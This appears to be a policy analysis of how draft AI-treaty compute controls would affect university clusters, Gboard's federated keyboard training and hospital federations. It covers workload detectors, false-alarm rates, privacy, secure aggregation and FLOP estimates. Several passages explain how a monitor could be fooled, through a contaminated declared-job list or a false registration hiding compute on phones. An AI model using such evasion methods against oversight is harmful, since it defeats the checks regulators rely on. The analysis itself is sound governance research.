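The 65 scientific runs are the most important part of the data for universities, but they make up less than 5% of it. Rahman and Tajdari name two examples, fast Fourier transforms (which break a signal into frequencies) and n-body simulations (which track particles that pull on one another). They don't name molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms in a protein or a material move and is one of the main scientific uses of graphics processors. The tests did cover some of the calculations in molecular dynamics programs, since these programs compute forces between particles and many use Fourier transforms. But a complete program combines these steps with its own timing and also depends on the computer's ordinary processor.

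The gap matters because scientists run these programs on the chips the detectors are meant to monitor. For example, *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) measured two widely used molecular dynamics packages, GROMACS and AMBER, on A100, H100 and H200 chips.

There is some indirect evidence that scientific programs can resemble training. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang et al., 2026) sorted 18 programs by how often, and how far, they pushed a chip towards or above its rated power. Training the language model LLaMA2 fell into the same class as LSMS, which calculates the properties of materials, and DeePMD, which uses machine learning to speed up molecular dynamics. LAMMPS, another molecular dynamics program, fell into a different class. A detector might still tell training from LSMS and DeePMD, because detectors rely heavily on timing and the classes ignore when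 the power spikes occur. But the difference between DeePMD and LAMMPS suggests that testing one molecular dynamics program wouldn't be enough to clear the others.

A second approach is to measure the chip from outside, so that its owner can't alter the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled it about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with about 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

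Most of the 25 non-AI workloads were single operations that the chip repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers, multiplying matrices or calculating a Fourier transform, and one was an idle chip. None was a complete scientific program, so this study provides even less evidence about molecular dynamics than Rahman and Tajdari's does.

A detector can do badly on unfamiliar lawful work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings of a language model reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. One version flagged 2.4% of the recordings as training. The other, which was trained to detect disguised training, flagged all of them.

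Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied a cheaper option, a single power meter for a whole facility. In their simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But their classifiers also flagged each of five simulated non-training loads in at least 97% of cases. These included a non-AI program that alternated between heavy and light work at about the pace of training, and a power controller that kept switching up and down. They conclude that the meter detects a regular schedule, not training itself, and that no software can distinguish two jobs with the same power trace. Many scientific simulations repeat the same calculation for each time step, so some could have a schedule like this. It is unknown how many do, because the study used no measurements from a real facility.

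### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a computing centre runs 100,000 jobs that aren't training and 100 that are. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, a monitor would flag 3,060 of the other jobs (100,000 × 0.0306) and 99 of the training jobs (100 × 0.989). About 3% of the 3,159 alarms would be for training jobs. If each alarm took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 1,580 hours checking them, most of a working year for one person.

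In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, 97% of the alarms were real. The detector is the same in both cases, but more than half of their data was training, whereas in this example only one job in a thousand is. The general formula for the share of real alarms is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of jobs that are training, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. When p is very small, the false alarms in the second term outnumber the real ones even if F is only a few per cent.

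This example applies the rates for 30-second windows to whole jobs, whose rates could be very different. A one-hour job has 120 windows. If errors were independent and the monitor flagged a job whenever any one window looked like training, it would flag about 98% of one-hour jobs that weren't training. Under the same assumption, it would almost never raise a false alarm if it waited until most of the windows looked like training.

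The errors probably aren't independent, though. A program that resembles training will do so in window after window, so watching it for longer only raises the monitor's confidence in the wrong classification. The program's owner would probably face a new alarm each time it ran, while a colleague with a different program might never have one. A centre could keep a list of known look-alikes, but somebody would have to investigate each program before adding it.

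Rahman and Tajdari say that false alarms can be reduced by adjusting the detector's threshold. The detector gives a probability, so a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers can require a higher probability before it raises an alarm, without rebuilding the detector. The monitor will then miss more training. The table illustrates this trade-off for the same 100,100 jobs. The first row uses the published rates, and the other two use invented rates.

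| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall | False alarms | Training jobs caught | Training jobs missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.06% | 98.9% | 3,060 | 99 | 1 | 3% |
| Higher (invented) | 0.5% | 95% | 500 | 95 | 5 | 16% |
| Much higher (invented) | 0.1% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 44% |

Even in the last row, more than half of the alarms are false, and the monitor misses a fifth of the training. Whether a regulator could accept that depends on what it is looking for. A run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks gives the monitor many chances to detect it, so a high threshold carries little risk of missing it. But a regulator worried about sites with only a few chips has more reason to keep the threshold low and accept more false alarms at universities.

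### Training that nobody has forbidden

Most training at a university is lawful, although the example so far has treated all training as suspicious. A detector that flags lawful training is working correctly, because its task is to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of ordinary training include an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that students often use for exercises. The detector learned to label such a run as training.

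Suppose now that 20,000 of the 100,000 other jobs are lawful training by students and researchers, and that the remaining 100 training jobs are the forbidden ones. At the published rates, the monitor would raise 22,327 alarms:

- 19,780 for lawful training
- 2,448 for jobs that aren't training
- 99 for forbidden training

Fewer than one alarm in 200 would lead to a forbidden run. Raising the threshold would reduce the 2,448 false alarms but would do much less to reduce alarms from lawful training, because lawful and forbidden runs use the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update. A detector that identified training perfectly would still flag all 20,000 lawful runs.

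The university would therefore need another way to clear them, and the obvious one is job size. A student who runs one chip for a weekend uses far fewer than the roughly 2,800 GPU-hours a run would need to reach the draft treaty's monitored threshold. Most computing centres already record how many chips each job used and for how long, so software could dismiss most of these alarms automatically. The remaining burden would fall on research groups with large jobs, and on anyone whose small jobs might be parts of a bigger run.

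Federated learning is an example of the second kind. When a hospital trains its copy of a shared model, its chips perform ordinary training, and an alarm would be correct. The hospital's records might show only a few GPU-hours. But a regulator worried about splitting would want the total for all the participating hospitals, which no single hospital's monitor can measure. The coordinator could supply the figure, though the regulator would then be relying on self-reporting, which the monitors were supposed to replace.

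Power measurements are of limited help in judging the size of a training run. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a facility may be allowed to train small models or fine-tune existing ones, and that their meter would detect those runs too. To estimate a run's size, the regulator would also need to measure total energy, and they think this would only weakly limit how much computation a cheating operator could hide.

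### Checking chips against a list of declared jobs

In Kimpson's study of a single H200, the operator declares which jobs the chip will run, and the verifier records the current the chip draws during each one. A monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current doesn't match these recordings. The monitor needs no examples of training because it only has to recognise the declared work.

This worked well for a chip with a very regular workload. The declared work was generating text with a small language model, processing prompts, and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour, which is too little to show how often a busy chip would cause a false alarm.

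An alarm in this system means that a program is undeclared, not that it is training AI. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs that weren't on the list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is correct behaviour, but it would make the system almost unusable at a university, where users change their code from day to day. Each new program would have to be declared and recorded before its first real run. One recording session might not be enough. In a small trial, a monitor trained on a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

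People soon notice if a lawful job is missing from the list, because the monitor raises alarms whenever that job runs. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

A contaminated list is more dangerous. If training takes place while the verifier is recording the approved jobs, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and may then miss it later. The verifier would have no sign of the problem, because the monitor raises no extra alarms about approved work. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still flags it.

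On a shared cluster, a student could easily contaminate the list by accident. One training job during the recording session might be enough, so the university would probably have to clear other users off the machines each time it added a program. Declarations seem better suited to a company that runs the same few services all day, which limits their value as an exemption for universities.

### What the readings reveal, and to whom

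Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the monitor has no access to the code, the model or the training data. Nobody could reconstruct a patient's record from a chip's temperature, recorded once a second. But the readings reveal when a chip was training and for how long. Combined with the computing centre's job log, they would show which research group had started training a model, perhaps months before it published anything. Secure aggregation, which hides each participant's update in federated learning, wouldn't hide the power draw of the machine that calculated it.

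More detailed measurements can reveal more than the type of workload. In a thesis on consumer graphics cards, Motta (2026) used timing signals to identify the general type of workload, then the family of AI model and in some cases the specific model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical side channels to recover a model's structure and parameters, and even text that users had entered. Their own study only sorted jobs into types, but a probe that takes ten million samples a second collects far more data than that requires, and the university would have to trust whoever kept the recordings.

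Research computing centres already collect data of this kind. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analysed chip readings from users' jobs on Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer, and found that memory, not computing speed, was the bottleneck for 81% of the jobs. Centres can use such results to find wasteful jobs and plan their next machine. The categories in the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, such as "compute-heavy" and "memory-active", likewise describe the load on a chip, not the user's purpose.

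For these users, the main change would be who receives the data. Rahman and Tajdari consider both a cloud provider monitoring its customers and a regulator monitoring chip owners. A university centre that monitored its own users could keep the readings on campus and report only the alarms it couldn't explain. A hospital with its own server would have no such intermediary, so the regulator would probably receive its readings directly.

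O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, favour monitoring chips but warn that sending data to a government agency adds another place it could leak from, and that the agency might use it for surveillance. They cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to give officials access to encrypted phone calls. It drew strong criticism, and few people ever used it. To avoid a repeat, they suggest monitoring only the highest-risk chips, exempting gaming cards, and sharing data only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Exempting gaming cards would protect most volunteers, but not universities with data-centre chips.

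Collecting the readings takes very little computing time or storage. Rahman and Tajdari found that it didn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling method they cite adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. For the 96-chip cluster, nine readings per chip per second come to about 75 million numbers a day, which would fit easily on a memory stick.

Making the readings trustworthy would be much more expensive. The detector is useful against a dishonest owner only if the owner can't alter what the chip reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust. Rahman and Tajdari want a protected way to read the counters, a signed channel to the verifier, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. O'Gara and colleagues warn that protective enclosures might hinder repairs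 and that false tamper alerts could interrupt work.

Until such chips exist, regulators would have to rely on sensors outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their probe requires physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up to Rahman and Tajdari's work that would add a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. The parts are cheap, at $400 for the camera and $150 for a current probe, but the microphones might also pick up conversations in the machine room. A single power meter for the building would be much less intrusive, but the university couldn't use it to identify which user had set off the alarm.

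## Phone keyboards that learn from typing

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as people type and corrects their mistakes. It had over a billion installs by 2019, and much of its language ability comes from training on users' own phones. The models are so small that training them takes far less compute than even the draft treaty's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Other kinds of rules could still affect them, because thousands of privately owned phones train one model together and Google tries to make it impossible to see what any one phone contributed.

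### How a phone takes part

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's original system. A phone can take part only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so that training doesn't slow it down, drain the battery or use up the owner's data allowance. It also needs at least 2 gigabytes of memory.

Each round follows the steps of federated averaging, with some additions for phones. When a phone contacts Google's server, it uses an Android security feature to prove that it is a genuine device running a genuine app, without identifying its owner. The server usually selects 130% of the phones it needs, because some drop out and others are slow, and tells the phones it didn't select when to try again. Each selected phone downloads the current model and a plan with the training instructions. It trains the model on text that the keyboard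 has stored and sends back the resulting changes. Training stops if the owner unplugs the phone or starts using it.

Each training round for the model that predicts the next word took two to three minutes. In the United States, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, because most phones are idle and charging at night.

### How Google hides what one person typed

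The changes to a model can reveal the text that caused them. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked Gboard's next-word model and recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed. They could also put the words in order to reconstruct whole sentences. Adding noise on the phone didn't stop them. Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018), who first trained this model on phones, acknowledged in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* that users had to trust the server not to examine individual uploads.

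Secure aggregation reduces the need for that trust, because the server can recover only the sum of the updates. In a simplified version, each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, three phones might have updates of 4, 1 and 7 for one parameter. The first and second phones share 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 30.

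- The first phone sends 4 + 50 + 20 = 74.
- The second sends 1 − 50 + 30 = −19.
- The third sends 7 − 20 − 30 = −43.

The server can't learn anything about a single phone's update from any of these numbers, but they add up to 12, the correct sum. The full protocol has extra steps so that the server can still recover the sum if some phones disconnect. The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, so Google split large rounds into groups of at most a few hundred and added up the groups' sums. Even so, the method was slow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used it for only two of the more than twenty models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023).

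All of those models had a second protection, differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the finished model. It guarantees that the model would be much the same if any one phone had not taken part in training. Each phone shrinks any update larger than a fixed limit, and the server adds random noise to the sum of the updates. Xu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of seven times that limit, which is enough to hide any single phone's update. Each round included at least 6,500 phones, so dividing the sum by 6,500 reduced the noise to about a thousandth of the limit, and the model could still learn.

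### How much computing the phones do

Hard and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 million parameters in 3,000 rounds. About 1.5 million phones took part and processed 600 million sentences, or 400 each. In a separate sample of text from Google's servers, the average sentence had 4.1 words. That makes about 2.46 billion words, and counting each word as one token gives

C = 6 × 1.4 million × 2.46 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP

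This is about 480,000 times below the 10^22 threshold. An H100 at full speed could do the same arithmetic in 21 seconds, while the phones took four to five days. The sentences on the phones were probably longer, because the server sample contained only short snippets, but even if they were ten times as long, the run would still be about 48,000 times below the threshold.

Google's later models are larger and train for longer. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English model that trained for 8,616 rounds over 85 days, with 6,500 phones per round. The largest model it mentions has 10 million parameters. The table includes estimates for the 85-day run and for the longest run in Xu and colleagues' paper. Both estimates assume that each phone processed as much text per round as in 2018, and use the largest model size that might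 apply.

| Training run | Parameters | Words or tokens | FLOP | Times below 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, 2018 | 1.4 million | 2.46 billion | 2.1 × 10^16 | 480,000 |
| Brazilian Portuguese, 2023 | 4.4 million | 38 billion | 1.0 × 10^18 | 10,000 |
| English, reported in 2026 | 10 million | 92 billion | 5.5 × 10^18 | 1,800 |
| One user's model on one iPhone, 2026 test | 3 billion | 1.6 million | 2.8 × 10^16 | 350,000 |

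The last row comes from a research test, not a product. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) adapted a language model to individual users on an iPhone 17 Pro. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) had already personalized Gboard's 1.4-million-parameter model in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, raising its average accuracy by 14.5%. The 2026 model is about 2,000 times larger.

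The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on, an adapter. This avoids about a third of the usual arithmetic, but the phone repeats the forward pass to save memory, which adds roughly the same amount back. The formula C = 6ND therefore still gives a fair estimate. The longest history they tested had 987 product reviews, and the phone went through it three times. If each training example had about 530 tokens, the median for one of the users, the full run would take more arithmetic than all 1.5 million phones did in 2018. The run emptied a full battery before it finished.

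Nothing leaves the phone in this kind of training, but a company could combine such adapters from many users in the same way as Gboard's updates. A project with 6,500 phones per round and 3,000 rounds would reach the 10^22 FLOP threshold if each phone processed about 28,500 tokens each time it took part. At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured, each session would take less than five minutes and 2% of the battery. The threshold therefore wouldn't affect today's keyboards but might affect their successors. There are still practical obstacles, though, since the iPhone slowed to about half speed as it heated up and the app had to stay open with the screen on.

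A rule's effect also depends on whether it counts each model's compute separately. If a billion people each trained a personal adapter on 405 records, the shortest of the long histories that Geyko and colleagues tested, they would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although no single adapter would be dangerous.

### If the rule counts machines

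A limit on how many machines can train a model together would affect Gboard immediately. Daly and colleagues describe one run in which 8.5 million phones helped train a Japanese-language model over 38 days.

The draft treaty's limits aren't based directly on the number of machines, but they could have a similar effect because its definition of a cluster includes chips that share a workload. Scher and colleagues also count neural processing units as AI chips, and many recent phones have one. A training round using 6,500 phones, each with 2 gigabytes of memory, would have 13,000 gigabytes in total, ten times the treaty's limit. That limit might not apply because the phones' memory isn't reserved for AI, but the draft doesn't explain how to treat shared memory. The phones' combined speed could also bring them under the treaty. At the rate Geyko and colleagues measured, about 8,800 iPhone 17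 Pros would match the rated speed of 16 H100s, and Google's system already handled up to 10,000 phones at once in 2019.

The treaty requires a covered cluster to be in a declared facility, which makes no sense for phones in people's homes. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend the rule to apply to them. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and say that it shouldn't apply to obviously safe systems such as spellcheck. A keyboard that corrects typing is very similar to spellcheck, but the exception appears only in their commentary, not in the treaty's text.

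Google could stay under a limit on memory or machines by using fewer phones in each round, but this would weaken its users' privacy. Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones with noise of 0.54 times the maximum size of an update gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with noise of 7 times that maximum. If the treaty's memory limit restricted each round to 640 phones, Google would have to cut the noise to about 0.7 times the maximum to keep the same accuracy, which would make it easier to find out what people had typed.

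### If the rule monitors phones or their updates

Nobody has shown that workload detectors work on phones. Rahman and Tajdari tested theirs only on Nvidia chips. If a detector did work on phones, its record of training would often show when the owner was at home and asleep, because a phone trains only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. Location verification would be worse for privacy, because a phone, unlike a data-centre chip, goes wherever its owner does.

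Phone makers would also have to build the monitor into the operating system, because an iPhone app can read the battery level only in steps of about 5% and heat only on a four-level scale. The monitor would then be on every phone of that model, including those of people who had turned federated learning off. As at universities, lawful training would set off most of the alarms.

Scher and colleagues reject this kind of surveillance even though they want strict controls on data centres. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". This is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict AI research.

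Inspecting individual updates conflicts with secure aggregation, which keeps the server from ever having a readable update from any one phone. A regulator could see one only by banning the technique or requiring a secret way around it. An official, or a thief with the official's access, might then use Suliman and Leith's attack to recover what the phone's owner typed.

The regulator could measure the size of the run without seeing individual updates. Google knows how many parameters the model has, how many rounds it runs and how many phones finish each round. The phones can also use secure aggregation to report how many examples they trained on, which gives the server only the total. Those figures and the average length of an example are enough to calculate 6ND.

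The treaty's technical body could refuse a larger training run, above 10^22 FLOP, if it didn't get access to all the training data. Google couldn't provide that access because the text exists only on millions of phones. A future keyboard with a 3-billion-parameter model might therefore need a special exemption.

Liability could reduce privacy too. Google lets users opt out, and some probably would if they became liable for the finished model. Those who stayed would have less privacy, because training would have to use each of their phones more often. Xu and colleagues' results for two kinds of Portuguese suggest how much the number of phones matters. They estimated that Portugal had 830,000 suitable phones and Brazil 16.6 million. The measure of privacy loss was 1.86 for Portugal and only 0.45 for Brazil, even though Brazil's model trained for nearly seven times as many rounds.

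### What Google could register for everyone

Google is now moving the training off the phones. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected trusted execution environments to become more important. These are sealed areas of a server's processor whose contents even the server's operator can't read. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, the phone encrypts its training text and uploads it with a list of the programs that may use it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The phone checks that the list is in a public log before it uploads anything.

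This cut the training time for an English model from two months to three weeks and reduced the measured privacy loss by two thirds. People typed just as quickly with the new model. The training used as few as 14 server machines, so a rule based on the number of machines would hardly affect it.

But the change could also make Gboard lose an exemption. Federated learning usually means that the data stay on the device, and a lawmaker might well write the exemption in those words. Google's new system uploads the data in encrypted form, but Google still calls it federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on users' control of their data, not on where the computing happens.

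Google could file a single registration for all its users, so phone owners wouldn't have to file anything. The registration would include the model's size, the maximum number of training rounds, the number of phones per round and the training code. Google already publishes a log of the programs that may process users' data, and outsiders can check that the published source code produces the software in the log.

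The published code and the log don't reveal everything about a training run. The operator can load some settings while the program is running, and the log doesn't record them. If model size were one of these settings, the published code wouldn't reveal how much computing the run would use. Google could fix this by writing upper limits into the program. Daly and colleagues also concede that current sealed hardware has known security weaknesses. And the log covers only programs that use the phones' data, so it can't show whether Google later trains the released model further on other machines.

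Systems that still train on phones are harder to verify. Apple has built one for Siri and its keyboard, and Meta's Papaya system also computes updates on users' devices. With Google's old system, an expert could, with considerable effort, inspect the software on the phone but could not check what the server did. A regulator would mostly have to trust the company's registration.

For now, a dishonest company could use a false registration to hide a large amount of computing on phones, but not the training of a very large model. At the speed Geyko and colleagues measured, ten million iPhone 17 Pros could perform 10^24 operations if each ran for about 15 hours. But in federated averaging every phone has to hold the whole model, and iOS shuts down an app that uses more than about 6 gigabytes of memory. Geyko and colleagues could train an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model only on texts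 of up to 256 tokens, and training all of a model's parameters takes several times as much memory as running it.

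## Hospitals that train a model without pooling records

Google controls the software on the phones that train its keyboard, so it could register all of them at once. Hospitals that train a shared model usually have no single company in charge. Each hospital answers to its own lawyers and ethics board, and takes part because its patients' records can stay where they are. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty would require access to all the training data, which here means those records. Hospital projects are still too small for that rule to apply, but some now adapt general-purpose models whose original training took more than 10^22 FLOP.

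### A brain-tumour model from 71 sites

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant brain tumour, but with about 3 cases per 100,000 people it is too rare for one hospital to collect a large and varied set of scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline these tumours on MRI scans, which helps doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy. The data covered 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Forty-nine of the sites, mostly hospitals and university medical centres, trained the model. Six others only tested the results, and the scans from the remaining 16 came from a public collection.

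Each site needed a graphics card with at least 11 gigabytes of memory, about a seventh of what an H100 has, and most used a dedicated workstation. Before training, the sites stripped identifying details from the scan files and removed the skull and face from the images, because software can reconstruct a face from a scan. A server at the University of Pennsylvania then ran federated averaging for 73 rounds.

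Each site's ethics board approved the use of its scans, and the patients consented, but the governance was fairly informal. The project relied on sites that already trusted one another, and the team confirmed who was taking part through personal contact.

Pati and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both outlines) / (volume inside the model's outline + volume inside the expert's outline)

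Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On the tumour core, the part that matters for surgery, a model trained only on the public scans scored 0.62 at the participating sites. The federated model scored 33% higher, and 27% higher at the six sites that had only done testing.

This comparison favors the federated model, because the public collection had only 231 patients. In a harder test, the four sites with the most data each trained a model alone, starting from the public one, and Pati and colleagues averaged the four models' predictions. The federated model was not significantly better than this combination, although the four sites had only about a third of the data. An earlier federated model, trained on 42% of the data, did about as well as the final one.

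Small hospitals probably benefit more from federated learning than large ones. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals to predict who would die. Federated models substantially outperformed local ones mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

A site with unusual data may even do better alone. Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating real-world challenges*, linked a university hospital, a technical university and the drug company Roche to analyse skin-cancer samples. The federated model was best at outlining tumour tissue across all three sets of samples, but a model trained on one set alone beat it on that set.

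These results suggest that large hospitals that gain little from a federation would leave first under regulation, because they have little reason to put up with inspectors. If they left, the small hospitals would lose the data they benefit from most.

### The Cancer AI Alliance

The Cancer AI Alliance, founded in 2024, has fewer sites and much more money. It connects four American cancer centres: Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. It is supported by seven technology partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Dana-Farber, the centres share one technical, legal and governance structure, and the first eight projects use de-identified data from over a million patients.

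One project aims to predict which patients with advanced cancer need early radiation to prevent fractures and other bone damage. Researchers at Fred Hutch will first choose a model design using their own data. The participating centres will then train the model by federated learning on about 70% of their data and test it on the remaining 30% (Fred Hutch, 2026).

Another project is closer to what worries regulators. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes a team that is fine-tuning a large language model on health records to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results. One of the alliance's leaders at Johns Hopkins also hopes to use the records of more than a million patients to develop foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

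The alliance's platform runs across several companies' clouds, but in their announcements, the centres don't specify the chips at each site or compare the shared models with what each centre could train alone. In March 2026 the projects were still in testing. The first result from all four centres' data was a chart comparing how long lung-cancer patients survived on two drugs.

### How long approvals already take

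A federation still involves paperwork, even though the records stay in place. Information security officers at the participating sites interviewed Pati and colleagues. The sites' security teams also had access to the project's source code, and it helped that the code was open. Afterwards, 92% of the sites that had trained the model said the instructions for connecting securely to the server were easy to follow and essential for speeding up the reviews. Pati and colleagues still describe coordinating the sites as a "huge roadblock" for studies of this kind.

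Schoenpflug and colleagues needed several weeks to find suitable hardware and decide where to put it on each network. Their server needed an open port, which hospital and company networks treat as a security risk, so they rented a server from Amazon and let only approved addresses connect. The university hospital also had to move its machine to a separate research network.

Larger consortia have taken longer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* reports more than a year of planning and $40 million in funding. The US National Cancer Institute has built its own network in stages. After a pilot with two other institutions, it spent 2025 testing connections with three cancer centres, and in 2026 it is funding four centres to train together. The institute's *Federated Learning* reports that the sites have been working on a member agreement and that bylaws are still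 in progress.

These delays were observed, but they include both legal work and engineering, so they don't show how long the approvals alone took. They suggest that requiring approval from another authority would add a step to an already long process. A change to who may see the records could also send a project back to every site's ethics board.

### How far hospitals are from 10^22 FLOP

The brain-tumour network isn't a language model, so the formula C = 6ND doesn't fit it. It processes blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 image points, and one full-size layer takes roughly

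128³ × 27 × 30 × 30 × 2 ≈ 1.0 × 10^11 operations

The 27 is the number of neighbouring points that go into each result, and the two 30s are the numbers of values per point before and after the layer. If the whole network takes as much computation as 12 such layers, and training takes three times as much as running it, then training on each block takes about 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP. The sites trained on one block per patient in each round, about 334,000 blocks in total (4,579 training patients × 73 rounds). That comes to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the draft treaty's monitored threshold. The 12 layers are a guess, but with ten times as many, the run would still use only about 1/800 of the threshold.

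Language models come much closer to the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 240 billion tokens, while fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. For the Cancer AI Alliance, 10 billion tokens would mean about 10,000 for each of a million patients, or roughly 7,500 words of medical history. Reaching the threshold in one pass over the data would take 240,000 tokens per patient with that model, or 24,000 with a model of 70 billion parameters. A record of 24,000 tokens is plausible for someone with years of cancer treatment if the hospitals include doctors' notes.

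| Training run | Parameters | Data | FLOP | Compared with 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour federation | – | 334,000 image blocks | 1.2 × 10^18 | 8,000 times below |
| Fine-tuning a medium-sized model | 7 billion | 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 24 times below |
| Fine-tuning a large model | 70 billion | 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^21 | 2.4 times below |
| Training a medium-sized model from scratch | 7 billion | 240 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10^22 | Equal |
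| Gemma 3, smaller base for MedGemma | 4 billion | 4 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^22 | 10 times above |
| Gemma 3, larger base for MedGemma | 27 billion | 14 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10^24 | 230 times above |

The last two rows matter because hospitals have started to adapt such models. As of 2026, the National Cancer Institute's network is adapting MedGemma, a medical model that Google built from its general-purpose Gemma 3, to match cancer patients with clinical trials. Each centre trains a small adapter, and the network combines them. Even with the larger version of MedGemma, the centres would have to process about 62 billion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP.

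Medical foundation models have already passed the threshold, but the companies that trained the base models did nearly all of that computing. Under the draft treaty, hospitals could keep using MedGemma and adapting it within the limit for older models. But a company training a replacement as large as the bigger Gemma 3 model would exceed the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The ban on large training runs might therefore affect hospitals that depend on such models before any inspector had a reason to visit them.

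Two other parts of the draft could affect hospitals sooner. The first concerns related training runs. If the treaty's technical body added them up, 24 fine-tuned models of the 7-billion-parameter kind would together reach 10^22 FLOP, and the Cancer AI Alliance plans dozens of models of unknown size. The second is the memory limit for clusters. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes a network in which every site has a 24-gigabyte graphics processor and trains a model of about 11 million parameters. If chips that share a workload count as one cluster, 54 hospitals with that equipment would have 1,296 gigabytes, just over the limit of 1,280. They would have to register their chips and accept monitoring to train a model hundreds of times smaller than MedGemma.

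### Inspecting a training run in 49 places

If a future federation did exceed 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it and be present at "the training facility". In a federation like the brain-tumour project, it is unclear which site that would be. The server in Pennsylvania distributed the shared model, but the only computing it did was to average models. The scans and nearly all the computing were at the other sites.

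If the rule applied to every site that trains, the brain-tumour project would have needed two inspectors at each of 49 sites. One pair spending a week at each site would take almost a year. Federated averaging would make the delay worse, because approved hospitals would have to wait for the others unless the project started without them.

The inspectors would also see more than the researchers did. Pati and colleagues never had access to most of the scans, and they noticed mistakes in one site's tumour outlines only because the model scored unusually badly there. Kryś and colleagues count it as a benefit of decentralized methods that data owners in different countries can cooperate without sending their data abroad. A hospital that refuses to show its records to a partner in the same city might struggle to explain to patients why inspectors from two foreign governments may read them.

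Scher and colleagues anticipated some of this. Their draft has several protections for sensitive data, and their notes name personal health information as something these should cover:

- Staff of the treaty's technical body would see the data only under supervision.
- The hospital would log their access, in as much detail as the data's sensitivity requires.
- Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the facility.
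- The technical body could approve a secure way to review data and code without going to the site.

The first three are sensible and would make it harder to copy records unnoticed. Remote review would save a lot of travel, but it would replace only the visit to look at the data. Inspectors would still have to approve the run in person.

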